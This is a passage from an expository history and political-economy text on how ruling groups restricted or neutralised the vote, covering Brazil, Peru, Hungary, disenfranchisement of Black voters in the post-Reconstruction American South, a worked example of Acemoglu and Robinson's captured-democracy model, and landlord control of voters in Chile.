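This makes Brazil a weak test of the theory's main claim, since Brazilian elites had not extended the vote to calm unrest. But it is good evidence of how easily a government can take the vote away. In January 1880 crowds in Rio de Janeiro rioted against a tax of twenty réis on tram fares, and the government later dropped the tax. A year after the riots parliament took the vote from around a million people, and no similar riots followed, perhaps because the vote had never brought the poor much. The republic abolished the income requirement in 1889, but illiterate Brazilians got the vote back only in 1985.

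Peru's constitution of 1860 allowed a man to vote if he could read and write, headed a workshop, owned land or paid tax. Many illiterate indigenous peasants qualified because they owned land or paid tax. In 1895 Nicolás de Piérola took power after a civil war, in alliance with the party of the coastal planters and bankers. That November an amendment removed every qualification except literacy. Supporters argued that illiterate voters did what landlords and officials told them. An electoral law of 1896 made elections direct and put a national board in charge of them, but it kept voting public. This casts doubt on the supporters' argument, because a secret ballot could have protected dependent voters from pressure.

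Peru's voter registers before 1896 were local, so no firm national count exists of how many men lost the vote. It must have been a large share, because well over half of Peruvian adults were still illiterate in 1940. The literacy rule fell hardest on speakers of Quechua and Aymara in the highlands. The constitution required two successive congresses to approve an amendment, but this evidently did not protect them. Illiterate Peruvians regained the vote under the constitution of 1979.

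Some highland communities had posed a threat ten years before the amendment. Peasants armed themselves during the war with Chile, and in 1885 rebels opposed to taxes and forced labour captured the city of Huaraz. By 1895 the government had put these movements down, and the theory predicts a cut once such a threat has passed. But the peasants had held the vote since well before their revolts, so the cut did not break a promise they had won by revolting.

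### Hungary, 1922

Hungary is the clearest case of a broad franchise that lasted only as long as outsiders protected it. After revolutions in 1918 and 1919, a conservative government took over, and the Allies would recognise it only if it held elections on a broad franchise. A decree of November 1919 gave a secret vote to most men and women over 24, about 40 percent of the whole population.

Hungary ratified the peace treaty in 1921, and Allied pressure eased. In February 1922 Prime Minister István Bethlen let the assembly's term expire without a new electoral law, then issued his own rules by decree. They required more schooling and longer residence, raised the minimum age for women to thirty, and restored open voting everywhere except in Budapest and the larger towns. The electorate fell to about 28 percent of the population, and Bethlen's party won a comfortable majority that summer. A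 1938 law restored the secret ballot in the countryside.

### What the devices did

The table gives the main figures, several of which are approximate. The earlier figure for Brazil is the number of voters in the first stage of an indirect election.

| Case | Device | Electorate before | Electorate after | End of the cut | Had the threat that won the vote faded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1849 | Three tax classes, open vote | Nearly all adult men | Same men, unequal votes | 1918 | Yes |
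| France, 1850 | Three years' residence | 9.9 million | 6.7 million | 1851–52 | Yes |
| Brazil, 1881 | Proof of income, then literacy | About 1.1 million | About 145,000 | 1889 (income), 1985 (literacy) | No threat had won it |
| Colombia, 1886 | Literacy or property | All adult men (1853) | No firm count | 1936 | Yes, decades earlier |
| Peru, 1895 | Literacy | No firm count | No firm count | 1979 | No threat had won it |
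| Saxony, 1896 | Three tax classes | 536,000 | About 657,000, unequal votes | 1909 (replaced), 1918 | No threat had won it |
| Hungary, 1922 | Schooling, age, residence, open vote | About 40% of population | About 28% of population | 1938 (open vote) | Yes |

The size of the electorate is a poor measure of what these laws did. In Saxony, the number of voters rose after the 1896 law, but the Social Democrats lost all their seats in the Landtag. Measuring democracy by the share of people with the vote would wrongly show the change as progress.

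A residence rule is the easiest restriction to defend in public, because it names no class and every country needs some such rule. It is also fairly well targeted, because it excludes people who move for work. But *Statistique électorale* calls the French law a disguised mutilation of universal suffrage and says that the public recognized it as such.

Literacy tests mainly removed rural people from the electorate. In Brazil and Peru, most of those removed were people whom the elite already looked down on because of race. White Southerners in the United States were adopting similar tests in the 1890s. The exclusion can last, even though anyone can in principle learn to read, because the government that benefits from it also decides how many schools to build.

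Legislators could also give a practical reason for excluding illiterate people. Before ballots had printed symbols and photographs, it was difficult to run a secret ballot for people who could not read. Przeworski found that elections with a literacy requirement were more often secret than elections with an income requirement, and he thinks this difficulty is part of the explanation. But the difficulty did not make exclusion necessary. Guatemala's rules of 1945 and 1946 let literate citizens vote in secret and illiterate ones vote openly. In Peru the reason did not apply, because voting was public.

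Open voting takes no one's name off the register, so it is harder to see in the statistics than any other device. Przeworski found that incumbents or their chosen successors won 92 percent of the 449 elections they contested under public voting, against 76 percent of the 1,937 they contested under a secret ballot. After he allowed for the year, income per head, the size of the electorate and whether the election was direct, the gap was still about 13 percentage points. This does not prove that open ballots caused the victories, since governments strong enough to win may also be strong enough to keep voting public.

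Governments seldom moved from secret to open voting. Przeworski found eleven such changes, compared with 37 from open to secret, and all eleven countries later returned to secret voting. Hungary's 1922 move to open voting was unusual, and it exposed rural voters to the landlords and officials on whom they depended.

Weighted voting is the most open of these devices, because the law states that some votes count for more. Retallack gives a small example of how uncomfortable this made officials in Saxony. In 1909 a publisher offered the interior ministry three hundred copies of a map showing the new Landtag districts over the Reichstag districts. Georg Heink, the official who had drawn the new districts, refused them. Retallack thinks Heink had reason to worry about how working-class voters would interpret the map.

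Weighted voting lasted a shorter time in Saxony than literacy tests did in Brazil and Peru, perhaps because Saxon workers could still vote. The state's statisticians kept publishing how many of them voted for socialist candidates, so anyone could compare that number with the number of socialist seats. There was no such count for illiterate Peruvians and Brazilians, so nobody could say how they would have voted. But Prussia's weighted system was just as public and survived for 69 years, so visible injustice was clearly not enough to end it without a split among the people who benefited.

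## How Black men lost the vote in the American South

The rulers of France, Prussia and Brazil could rewrite their electoral laws once they had enough troops or enough votes in parliament. White Southerners who wanted to stop Black men from voting after the American Civil War had a harder legal problem, because from 1870 the federal constitution forbade states to deny a man the vote on account of his race. They got round it first with violence and fraud, then with confusing ballots, and finally with taxes and tests whose wording did not mention race. Black men in the South first registered in large numbers in 1867. Georgia, the last former Confederate state to adopt a literacy test, did so in 1908.

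### The grant and the army behind it

The war freed more than four million enslaved people. Andrew Johnson, who became president after the murder of Abraham Lincoln in 1865, wanted to conciliate the old Southern elite. The Radical Republicans in Congress wanted full political rights for the freed people, and they gained the upper hand when their party swept the elections of 1866. In March 1867 Congress passed the first Reconstruction Act over Johnson's veto.

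Frieden, Grossman and Lowery (2026), in *Was freedom road a dead end?*, describe what followed. About 20,000 soldiers at first occupied ten Southern states. Before a state could govern itself again, it had to write a new constitution that guaranteed civil and political rights. Black men rushed to register, and in 1868 they helped elect Ulysses Grant, who was friendlier to their cause than Johnson. Republicans supported Black suffrage partly on principle and partly because they could not win in the South without Black votes. The victors in the war imposed the wider franchise on Southern landowners, who had promised nothing, so the case is more useful for understanding what happens to the vote after people gain it than why ruling groups promise it.

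The Fifteenth Amendment, which took effect in 1870, forbids the federal government and the states to deny the vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude". Because it banned only these grounds and did not grant the vote outright, states could still deny the vote for other reasons, such as poverty or illiteracy.

Roughly a third of Southerners were Black, and in several states Black voters were the majority. For a few years Republicans dominated elections in much of the region. According to Broadstreet's *Sustaining Democracy with Force*, a blog post about research by the political scientist Jeffrey Jensen and two co-authors, more than a thousand Black men were elected to state constitutional conventions and legislatures between 1868 and 1878. The post also quotes James Garfield, then a congressman and later president, who wanted new civil governments in the South with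 "a cordon of bayonets behind them".

### What the soldiers changed

Twenty thousand soldiers were too few to watch ten states, and most freed people lived in the countryside, far from any garrison. An official of the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that helped former slaves until 1872, wrote that "the wrongs increase just in proportion to the distance from the United States authorities". Because the army's presence was uneven, researchers can compare counties that had soldiers with counties that had none.

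In *Democratization, De Facto Power, and Taxation*, Chacón and Jensen (2019) combined three comparisons: occupied counties with unoccupied ones, counties with many Black residents with those with few, and the years of occupation with the years around them. Among counties with large Black populations, those occupied by the army levied higher taxes than those that were not. After the troops left, taxes fell further in those occupied counties than elsewhere. Voters in occupied counties were also more likely to elect Black politicians, and white supremacist groups committed fewer political murders there.

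The army did not choose its posts at random, so the comparison could mislead. Soldiers may have gone to towns where Black residents were already well organised, and those towns might have elected Black officials and raised taxes without them. But such towns should then have kept their taxes up after the soldiers left, and they did not. In the later study of legislators, Jensen and his co-authors deal with the problem differently. Congress kept shrinking the force, from roughly 200 posts in 1871 to 70 in 1876, so most posts had to close whatever was happening nearby. Voters still elected more Black legislators where soldiers were present.

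Frieden and colleagues measured the army's presence in more detail, using the number of troops, how long they stayed and how easily they could reach the surrounding area by rail or on horseback. They also found more Black registration, more Republican votes and more Black local officials where the federal government was strong. They found smaller social and economic gains in counties that depended on cotton, where planters still owned the land and most freed people worked it for a share of the crop.

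In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the army gave Black voters the de facto power they lacked, but only while it stayed and only in the places it could reach.

### Violence, fraud and the end of the occupation

The Ku Klux Klan, a white terrorist organisation, attacked Black voters and their allies from the first years of Reconstruction. The federal government showed that it could stop these attacks. Congress created the Department of Justice in 1870 and passed the Enforcement Acts in 1870 and 1871, largely to suppress the Klan, and by 1872 these measures had succeeded.

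The success did not last, for reasons that had little to do with the Klan. In 1872 Congress restored political rights to former Confederates, and the Democratic Party, which most of them supported, rebuilt its organisation. The Republicans lost votes because of a financial panic in 1873, and the army was closing its posts. The Democrats took back Arkansas in 1874, Virginia by 1875 and North Carolina in 1876. They therefore controlled much of the South before 1877, the usual date for the end of Reconstruction, when the parties settled the disputed presidential election of 1876 with a bargain that limited the role of the remaining troops. South Carolina's Republican government fell the same year.

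White attacks on Black politicians were more likely in counties that had raised more in tax. *Whitelashing* (Logan 2023) finds that an extra dollar of county tax per person in 1870 increased the likelihood of a violent attack by more than 25 percent. This is close to what the theory predicts, because Black voters had elected these politicians and used the vote to fund public services, and landowners paid much of the tax.

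Once the Democrats controlled the state governments, they could use their power over elections as well as force. Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2024) give examples in an unpublished draft, *Disenfranchisement*. Officials put polling places far from Black settlements, or moved them at the last minute and told only white voters. When federal prosecutors brought suits against poll managers in South Carolina, the governor asked the legislature to pay the managers' legal costs. Mississippi packed most of its heavily Black communities into one congressional district three hundred miles long and twenty miles wide.

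Officials also made up results. In *A Poll Tax by Any Other Name*, Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2012) left Texas out of their analysis partly because its counties often recorded more votes than residents.

### The vote after the troops had gone

Black men went on voting for another two decades, in declining numbers. In Mississippi, turnout in the presidential election of 1876 was about 75 percent, even in counties where well over half the eligible voters were Black. By 1884 turnout was falling across the state, and fastest in those counties.

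In other states the Black vote still decided who governed. In Virginia, Republicans joined a third party called the Readjusters, who wanted to refinance the state's public debt. The alliance won both chambers of the legislature in 1879 and later elected a governor and two United States senators. Democrats needed a campaign of violence and intimidation to remove them, and did not succeed until 1885. In North Carolina, Republican candidates for governor won roughly 45 to 49 percent of the vote through the 1880s.

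In the counties that Chacón and Jensen studied, taxes fell after the soldiers left, while many of the men who had voted for those taxes kept the vote until the 1890s. This supports the modest version of the commitment theory, in which the vote is harder to take back than a policy. But the vote was much less useful to these men once it no longer protected the policy. High turnout in the cotton counties also did not always mean that people were choosing freely. Frieden and colleagues note that landowners there controlled sharecroppers and labourers so tightly that they could count on huge Democratic majorities, by legal or illegal means.

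### Why the Democrats changed the rules

If fraud and intimidation were working, the Democrats had no obvious need to rewrite state constitutions, but in several states they did so after a scare. *Popular Support for Disenfranchisement in the United States* (Gray and Jenkins, 2024) describes these cases state by state.

In Arkansas, poor white farmers and Black Republicans backed a joint Union Labor Party ticket, which won 45.9 percent of the vote for governor in 1888 and 44.5 percent in 1890. The legislature passed a new ballot law in 1891 and proposed a poll tax in 1892. By 1898 the share of votes against the Democrats had fallen to 32 percent.

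In North Carolina the threat was greater because the opposition won. Republicans and Populists, a party of discontented farmers and workers, ran together in 1896, elected a Republican governor and controlled both chambers of the legislature. The Democrats answered with a campaign against "negro rule". White supremacists used violence across the state during the 1898 elections, and in Wilmington they drove out the elected city government by force. The Democrats then had the majorities they needed to put a poll tax and a literacy test to a popular vote, which they did in 1900.

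South Carolina's governor, Benjamin Tillman, led a movement of white farmers against the old planter families. In 1894 he set out to disenfranchise Black voters because he feared that his white rivals would recruit them. In Virginia, Senator Thomas Martin's Democratic machine relied on bribery and fraud, often at the expense of Black voters, and reformers called for a constitutional convention to stop it. Martin opposed the convention, but after voters approved it, he used it to take the vote from Black men, whom he considered the main threat to his control of the state.

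The historians Downs and Masur (2023) describe complaints of electoral fraud as common at the time, and largely fabricated or exaggerated. Politicians claimed that fraud was rampant, particularly where many Black people or immigrants lived, and used the claim to justify new voting restrictions. Fraud did occur in Virginia, but white politicians had organised it.

This timing fits the prediction that ruling groups act when the stakes rise, because Black voters with white allies could win control of a state, including its property taxes and farm policy. It fits less well with the prediction that experienced, organised voters are safe. By 1890 Black men had voted for more than twenty years and belonged to a national party with clubs, newspapers and officeholders. Their organisation gave opponents a reason to attack them, and it could not protect them without federal help.

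Constitutional change also had the advantage over fraud of being hard to reverse. A later legislature could repeal an ordinary statute, but undoing a constitutional amendment normally took a supermajority or a new convention. A party that excluded its opponents this way was protecting the exclusion from its own successors.

### The laws state by state

The table lists the main restrictions in the former Confederacy. The dates come from the 2024 draft by Jones and colleagues, except the date of the Arkansas ballot law, which comes from Gray and Jenkins. Most give the year a rule took effect, often a year or two after the state adopted it. Georgia and Texas had no ballot law of the kind counted here.

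| State | Ballot law | Poll tax | Literacy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 1892 | 1902 | 1903 |
| Arkansas | 1891 | 1893–1904, 1910 | None |
| Florida | 1889 | 1889 | None |
| Georgia | None | 1877 | 1908 |
| Louisiana | 1896 | 1900 | 1899 |
| Mississippi | 1891 | 1891 | 1892 |
| North Carolina | 1899 | 1902 | 1902 |
| South Carolina | 1882 | 1896 | 1896 |
| Tennessee | 1890 | 1890 | None |
| Texas | None | 1903 | None |
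| Virginia | 1894 | 1877–1882, 1904 | 1902 |

Mississippi's constitution of 1890 was the first of the new disenfranchising constitutions, and the convention adopted it without a popular vote. Voters in other states usually had some say. Gray and Jenkins collected county results for thirteen referendums held between 1892 and 1911 in seven former Confederate states, Maryland and Oklahoma. Ten of the thirteen passed.

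The restrictions did best at the polls in the counties with the largest Black populations. If the counts were honest, the people about to lose the vote had supported the change most strongly. Some white voters in those counties may have been unusually keen on it, but Gray and Jenkins think this cannot explain the pattern and that the elections were not free or fair. South Carolina's convention passed by 31,402 votes to 29,523. A little fraud could have produced that margin, and the historian they cite on that election concludes that an honest count would have defeated the convention.

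All three failures were in Maryland, a border state that had not joined the Confederacy. Its voters rejected literacy tests in 1905 and 1909 and a property test in 1911. The 1911 proposal was the only one of the thirteen that applied openly to non-white citizens, and it lost by the widest margin, 83,920 votes to 46,220. One explanation is that the opposition in Maryland could still get its votes counted. If so, the Southern results are weak evidence of what most voters there wanted.

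### How each rule worked

Ballot laws came early because a legislature could usually pass them as ordinary statutes. Before these laws, a man who could not read could vote by recognising his party's ballot by its colour or printed symbol. In 1882 South Carolina required a separate ballot for each office, placed in its own box. There were typically eight boxes, and one ballot in the wrong box spoiled the rest of that voter's ballots. Other states introduced an official ballot without party symbols and made voting secret, which prevented anyone from helping a confused voter.

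The secret ballot protected rural labourers in Hungary, but in the American South it worked as a reading test. About half a century earlier, the law there had often forbidden enslaved people to learn to read.

The poll tax was small, but sharecroppers saw little cash. Arkansas charged a dollar to register and required the voter to show his receipt on election day. Virginia charged $1.50, and both Virginia and South Carolina required payment six months before the election. A man had to find the money before the campaign had begun and then keep his receipt safe until he voted. Georgia's tax was cumulative, so at a dollar a year, a man who had missed ten years would have owed ten dollars before he could vote again.

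Literacy tests usually involved the state constitution. In South Carolina an applicant had to read any section the registration officer asked for, or own taxable property worth $300. In North Carolina he had to read and write any section the official chose. Between 1889 and 1913, nine states outside the South also began requiring voters to read English, often with immigrants in mind, according to History Matters, a history teaching website.

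An honest literacy test would also have excluded many white men. White delegates from poor counties objected, so conventions added loopholes. The understanding clause let a man who could not read register if he could explain a section that an official read to him. The old soldier clause exempted Civil War veterans. The grandfather clause exempted men who could have voted in 1867, or whose fathers or grandfathers could. It did not mention race, but hardly any Black Southerner qualified, because Louisiana's cutoff, 1 January 1867, came two months before the first Reconstruction Act.

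Louisiana kept its grandfather clause open for only three and a half months in 1898. The Louisiana magazine 64 Parishes reports that 111 Black men registered under it by declaring that their fathers were white voters. North Carolina's version lasted until 1908.

The loopholes worked less well than their drafters hoped. Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century*, an article on a partisan voting-rights site, reports that white registration in Louisiana fell by 40 percent in the two years after the state's 1898 constitution. Many poor white men apparently never claimed the exemption. It is unclear whether Democratic leaders minded, since poor white men had voted for Populists.

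The white primary excluded Black voters without a test. Southern Democrats allowed only white voters to take part in their primaries, the elections in which the party chose its candidates. The party could claim to be a private association, and so not bound by the Fifteenth Amendment, which restrained governments. Once the other rules had left the Republicans and Populists too weak to compete, the Democratic candidate nearly always won. A Black man who had paid his tax and passed his test could still vote in November, but by then the primary had effectively decided who would hold office.

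### What registrars did with neutral words

The Fifteenth Amendment required these rules to be worded neutrally, so local registrars discriminated when they applied them. A registrar decided which section of the constitution to test an applicant on, whether to read it aloud, and whether the answer was good enough.

Unlike most Southern states, Louisiana kept registration figures by race. 64 Parishes' *Louisiana v. the Franchise* (2025) gives 130,344 Black registered voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, a loss of about 99 percent. By 1940 there were 897. White registration also fell after 1898, but far less.

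After the Supreme Court struck down the grandfather clause in 1915, Louisiana held another convention in 1921 and adopted an understanding clause. An applicant had to give a "reasonable interpretation" of a section of the state or federal constitution, and nothing defined "reasonable". A federal court described how registrars used the clause in *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963). They could choose, for example, the sentence that every person has the natural right to worship God according to his own conscience. Even with a passage that sounds this simple, a registrar who wanted to fail an applicant could always find the explanation inadequate.

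For over thirty years registrars rarely used the clause, probably because so few Black people were trying to register. Then Black registration recovered, and in the mid-1950s white citizens' councils, local groups that opposed desegregation, began challenging Black voters already on the rolls. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Louisiana*, registrars in 21 parishes (Louisiana's counties) applied the test strictly from October 1956, and only to Black applicants.

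Other parishes did not enforce the clause, so researchers could compare the two groups. Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, found that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in parishes that enforced it, with little effect on white registration. They estimated the effect by comparing the change in registration in the two groups, and also by comparing parishes that had similar registration rates in 1950, before enforcement began.

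The appendix to *Suppressing Black Votes* applies the second method to 63 parishes. It estimates a fall of 29.8 points for Black residents, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 19.0 to 40.7. For white residents it estimates a fall of 2.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 7.3 to a rise of 2.8, so there may have been no effect on them.

The parishes that enforced the clause had larger Black populations, and officials there may also have obstructed Black voters in other ways. Some of the 30 points may therefore be due to intimidation. Keele and colleagues checked whether the two groups of parishes had followed different trends between 1940 and 1950. For Black registration, they found a five-point gap, which could easily be due to chance and is too small to explain the result.

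The estimate describes the 1950s and 1960s, although it is sometimes quoted as if it described the 1890s. It shows that officials can use a discretionary rule long after it is adopted. The convention of 1921 had given every registrar the means to exclude Black applicants, and officials used it a generation later, when they needed it, without a new law from any legislature.

In the autumn of 1962, the Reverend Joseph Carter, a fifty-five-year-old minister, went to register at the courthouse in St. Francisville, in West Feliciana Parish, where no Black person had registered for sixty years. A sheriff arrested him. He returned a year later with 42 other people, whom civil rights volunteers had coached weekly for the registration test. A crowd of about a hundred white residents threatened them while the registrar stalled for hours. Carter passed the test and was the only one of the group to register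 that day. The next night, armed white men drove to the homes of several of the others. Almost a century after the Fifteenth Amendment, registration rules and threats of violence were still being used together to keep Black people from voting.

### Did force or law do the work?

Scholars have argued for decades about whether laws did more to keep Black men from voting than fraud, violence and social pressure. In 1949 the political scientist V. O. Key argued that poll taxes and literacy tests only formalized "a fait accompli", because white Southerners had already driven most Black men out of politics by those other means. In 1974 the historian J. Morgan Kousser argued the opposite. He estimated Black turnout state by state and found that it fell more just after a state adopted its poll tax and literacy test than just before. He concluded that the earlier declines mattered mainly because they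 helped the laws to pass.

The dispute is hard to settle because officials seldom recorded turnout by race, so researchers have to infer it from county totals. Suppose turnout is 70 percent in a county with no Black residents and 45 percent in a county that is half Black. If white men voted at the same rate in both, Black turnout in the second county must have been 20 percent. But if white men in heavily Black counties also stopped voting, perhaps because the Democrats could no longer lose, the method wrongly attributes some of the drop in white turnout to Black men.

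Jones and colleagues defended the method in their 2012 paper. They argue that if white voters were reacting to Black political strength, white turnout in those counties should have risen as the campaign against Black voting intensified, but total turnout there fell. They also point to counties more than 65 percent Black, where turnout fell too much for lost white votes alone to account for it.

Their conclusion at that time lay between Key's and Kousser's. Both the laws and informal methods such as lynching reduced Black voting, and each reinforced the other. The laws were not the main cause, but they brought total exclusion forward by roughly ten to thirteen years. This paper grouped ballot laws and literacy tests together, so its results did not show which had reduced voting more.

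The 2024 draft separates them, covering ten states, without Texas, from 1876 to 1912. For each law, Jones and colleagues compared states that had just passed one with states that had none yet, and compared counties within each state that had larger and smaller Black populations. Passing any restrictive law reduced turnout by 16 to 22 percentage points more in a county whose voters were all Black than in one whose voters were all white.

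Ballot laws caused most of this. On the same scale, which compares an all-Black county with an all-white one, they account for 15 to 24 points. Poll taxes and literacy tests account for 5 or 6 points, which could be chance. The draft's summary gives smaller effects, 5 to 10 points for ballot laws and 1 to 3 or nothing for the others, about what the estimates imply for a county two-fifths Black. An older statistical method in the appendix finds a clear effect of 5 to 8 points for poll taxes and literacy tests, but a larger one for ballot laws.

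Turnout also declined steadily in a way that no statute explains. In counties with large Black populations, it fell from about 60 percent at the end of Reconstruction to near 10 percent by 1912. A rough calculation in the draft suggests that four and a half years of this background decline reduced turnout as much as a law did. The draft treats this figure with caution because the calculation assumes that violence and fraud lowered turnout at a constant rate.

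At first sight this favours Key, at least on the rules he was writing about. By the time most states adopted poll taxes and literacy tests, few Black voters were left for them to exclude. In Mississippi, for example, turnout was already much lower in counties with more Black residents by 1888, two years before the state's new constitution.

But Key argued that force had disenfranchised Black men and law had then ratified the result. Jones and colleagues group the ballot laws with violence and fraud, as ways of manipulating the vote, because they left men formally entitled to vote. The ballot laws could just as well count as legislation, and the evidence would then support Kousser considerably more, since an eight-box rule could keep men from voting without violence. Even in Mississippi, the final drop in turnout came after the law changed. Predicted turnout in an all-Black county was close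 to zero in 1892, the first presidential election under the new rules, but not in 1888.

Louisiana is even stronger evidence against Key's view that Black voting had ended before the laws were passed, because 130,344 Black men were still on the register there in 1896. Some of those names may have belonged to men whose landlords controlled their votes, and others may not have represented actual voters, so the register overstates how many were voting freely. Legislation removed the names, though some probably disappeared after the state changed its ballot and registration rules in 1896, before the constitution of 1898 took effect.

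The estimate that the laws saved ten to thirteen years also assumes that Black voting would have kept falling without them. North Carolina gives some reason to doubt this. Nearly twenty years after the troops left, Black voters and their white allies won the whole state government. The Democrats needed armed violence to take it back in 1898, and they might have had to do so again after any election they lost. After the 1900 amendment, Republicans still won around two-fifths of the vote for governor, but they never seriously threatened Democratic control in the next quarter century.

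## Control of voters who keep the vote

Southern landowners who could already count on their sharecroppers' votes had little to gain from a new electoral law, because the old one hardly hurt them.

Acemoglu and Robinson's *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006) presents a simple model of an elite that loses its legal monopoly on power but still gets the policies it wants. Their later work on captured democracy extends the model to cover many years.

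### How spending cancels the vote

The model has a few landowners and many workers, and the side with more power decides how the labour market works. Workers want a market where landowners must compete for labour and pay the full market wage, while landowners want to hold wages down so that each of them makes a profit.

Landowners buy their power by lobbying, bribing officials, controlling parties or paying men to intimidate voters. Workers have some power because they occasionally manage to organise. Nobody can predict when they will, so Acemoglu and Robinson treat this power as random. In their model, democracy adds a fixed amount to workers' power, which represents the legal advantage of having the vote.

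Workers in the model spend nothing on politics because one worker's contribution would barely affect the result, and he would get the higher wage whether or not he contributed. Each landowner is also tempted to let the others pay, but landowners contribute because there are few of them and each has far more to gain.

An illustrative example shows what follows. Suppose that the landowners act as one bloc and that winning is worth 5 to them. Write *s* for what the bloc spends, *a* for the power that the vote adds to the workers' side, and *x* for the workers' own strength that year. Money converts to power one for one, so the bloc wins when *s* is at least *x* + *a*. Suppose also that *x* has the density e^(−*x*), which makes weak years common and very strong years rare. If the bloc spends more than *a*, its chance of winning is 1 − e^(−(*s* − *a*)), and its expected gain after paying for its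 politics is

5 × (1 − e^(−(*s* − *a*))) − *s*.

A little more spending raises the chance of winning at the rate e^(−(*s* − *a*)), and each increase is worth 5 times as much in expected profit. The bloc should keep spending until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. That happens when 5 × e^(−(*s* − *a*)) = 1, or

*s* = *a* + ln 5 ≈ *a* + 1.61.

The bloc therefore aims for the same lead of 1.61 over whatever the vote adds.

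| Power the vote adds | Bloc spends | Bloc's chance of winning | Bloc's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no democracy) | 1.61 | 80% | 2.39 |
| 1 | 2.61 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 80% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

When democracy adds 1 to the workers' power, the bloc spends 1 more and wins as often as before. It matches each further increase in the same way until the addition reaches about 2.39, when the bloc has nothing left to gain. Beyond that point it gives up, and the workers always win.

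In the middle rows the workers get the wage they want one year in five, exactly as they did without the vote, although nobody has cancelled an election or struck a name off the register. A crowd that went home in exchange for the vote would have gained nothing, even though the elite had kept its word, so the vote can fail as a commitment while the legal right survives.

The elite does have to spend more to get the same result. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this waste may help explain why some democracies have disappointing economies. Because of this expense, the elite would still prefer to take the vote away if it could do so without spending much.

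### When the vote still counts for something

Acemoglu and Robinson call the exact cancellation a special case, which requires money to buy as much influence in a democracy as it did before. Suppose newspapers, courts or rival parties make bribery less effective, so that each unit of spending buys only 0.8 units of power under democracy. In the example, with the vote adding 1, the bloc would then spend about 2.98 and win 75 percent of the time instead of 80. The vote would help the workers a little and cost the elite more.

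Cancellation is also incomplete if each extra unit of influence costs more than the last. This seems likely, since the politicians who are easiest to bribe will presumably be bribed first. Full cancellation also depends on assuming that the vote adds a fixed amount of power, but in practice it may help workers most in the years when they are already organised.

In the longer model, the winners also choose next year's political system, and a stronger democracy can make the elite win more often. An elite that looks ahead knows that each year of democracy will force it to spend more, so it fights harder to end democracy now. But Acemoglu and Robinson find that if the vote gives the majority a large enough advantage, the elite may stop investing in politics altogether, and democracy becomes permanent. Moderate improvements in voters' legal power could therefore help them less than one large improvement.

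Acemoglu and Robinson get captured democracy in the strict sense by assuming that abolishing elections takes more power than setting wages. Democracy can then last a long time while the elite chooses the labour laws. The elite gets its preferred labour laws even more often under democracy than under its own rule, because its spending in a democracy brings low wages today and some chance of ending democracy. This result depends on particular assumptions about how the workers' strength varies at random. It also requires democracy to give citizens some other benefit, such as public services they like, or they would have no reason to keep it.

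The model also suggests that the vote can end capture when the prize is smaller. In the example, the prize might fall by half to 2.5 because factories now compete for the landowners' workers. Without the vote, the bloc would still win 60 percent of the time. If the vote adds 1, fighting on would cost the bloc more than it brought in, so the bloc would give up. The same vote made no difference when the prize was 5. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect political reform to work better when combined with economic reform.

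Comparisons between countries do not settle how common capture is. Some researchers find that democracies differ from dictatorships in wages, health or schooling, while others find no systematic difference in policy. Capture would explain a lack of difference, but so would elections that never transferred much legal power. Better evidence comes from places where one can see who controlled the voters and how.

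### Planters after the Civil War

Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South. Planters lost their slaves but kept most of their land, and they blocked plans to give land to the freed people. The South went on growing cotton with poorly paid workers with little schooling. Its income per person was about 70 percent of the national level before the Civil War and only about half in the 1940s.

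Ager, in *The Persistence of de Facto Power* (2013), tested this account by comparing counties, using the personal wealth of the richest planters before the war as a measure of how much de facto power they would have after it. Counties whose planters had been relatively wealthier did significantly worse economically in the decades after the war. He attributes this to the planters' lack of support for mass schooling, which would have given their workers other options. *Long Shadow of Slavery*, a study of former slave owners in Southern legislatures, cites his results in support of the view that planters used their land to keep political control.

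We can learn little about capture from the later decades, because by then white Southerners had taken the vote from most Black men by violence and registration rules. Ager's results for Reconstruction are more useful, since Black men were voting in large numbers. Ager found that planters in those years were better able to sustain land prices and plantation crop production in counties where they had more de facto power. This is what the model predicts for an elite with more money to spend and more to lose. But the richest planters had bought the best cotton land, which might have stayed in cotton whoever controlled the county.

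Other evidence from the South suggests that landowners' control did not completely cancel the effect of the vote. Counties with federal garrisons raised more tax while the soldiers were there, so Black voters did change policy when landowners could not easily intimidate them. Baland and Robinson, whose work on Chile comes next, cite a study by Suresh Naidu, who found that land prices rose after Southern states disenfranchised Black voters in the 1890s, because landowners then paid lower taxes. If landowners had already controlled everything those voters could do, taking away the vote would not have lowered their taxes. They controlled only part of it, and the rest gave them reason to take the vote away.

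From the 1940s on, machines began to pick the cotton and Black workers moved north, so landowners had less to gain from holding wages down. The civil rights movement and the federal government made intimidation harder. In the example, these changes correspond to a smaller prize and less power from each unit of spending.

### Chilean landlords and the ballot of 1958

James Robinson also studied capture in Chile, with the economist Jean-Marie Baland. Chile is an unusually clear case because one law changed how people voted without changing who could vote.

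Men who could read and write had been able to vote in Chile since 1874. Some progressive Chileans had opposed giving them the vote, because they expected the Conservatives to win easily in a countryside full of dependent workers. The most dependent were the *inquilinos*, who lived on a large estate and worked for its owner, often for generations. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson 2006) collects accounts of how landlords used them in elections. An owner taught his workers to sign their names, since only literate men could register, and went to the polls with them on election day. The practice was so widely accepted that people contesting an election argued that a vote against the landowner's wishes must be fraudulent.

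Until 1958 each party printed its own ballot papers. A voter had to ask for the paper of the party he wanted, so everyone near the polling station could see his choice. Landlords often gave their workers the ballots they wanted them to cast and drove them to the polling station.

A landlord could control these votes cheaply because he was already paying his workers more than they could earn elsewhere. He did so because he could not watch them all day, and a man works harder if he has a good job to lose. Suppose an *inquilino's* job is worth 10 to him and he could earn 7 on his own. If he left, he could also sell his vote to a party he liked for 1 and get satisfaction worth another 1 from voting as he pleased, so leaving would be worth 9. He therefore stays and votes as he is told, and the landlord sells the worker's vote to the Conservatives without raising his wage. If the job were worth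 only 8, the landlord would have to pay him more to control his vote.

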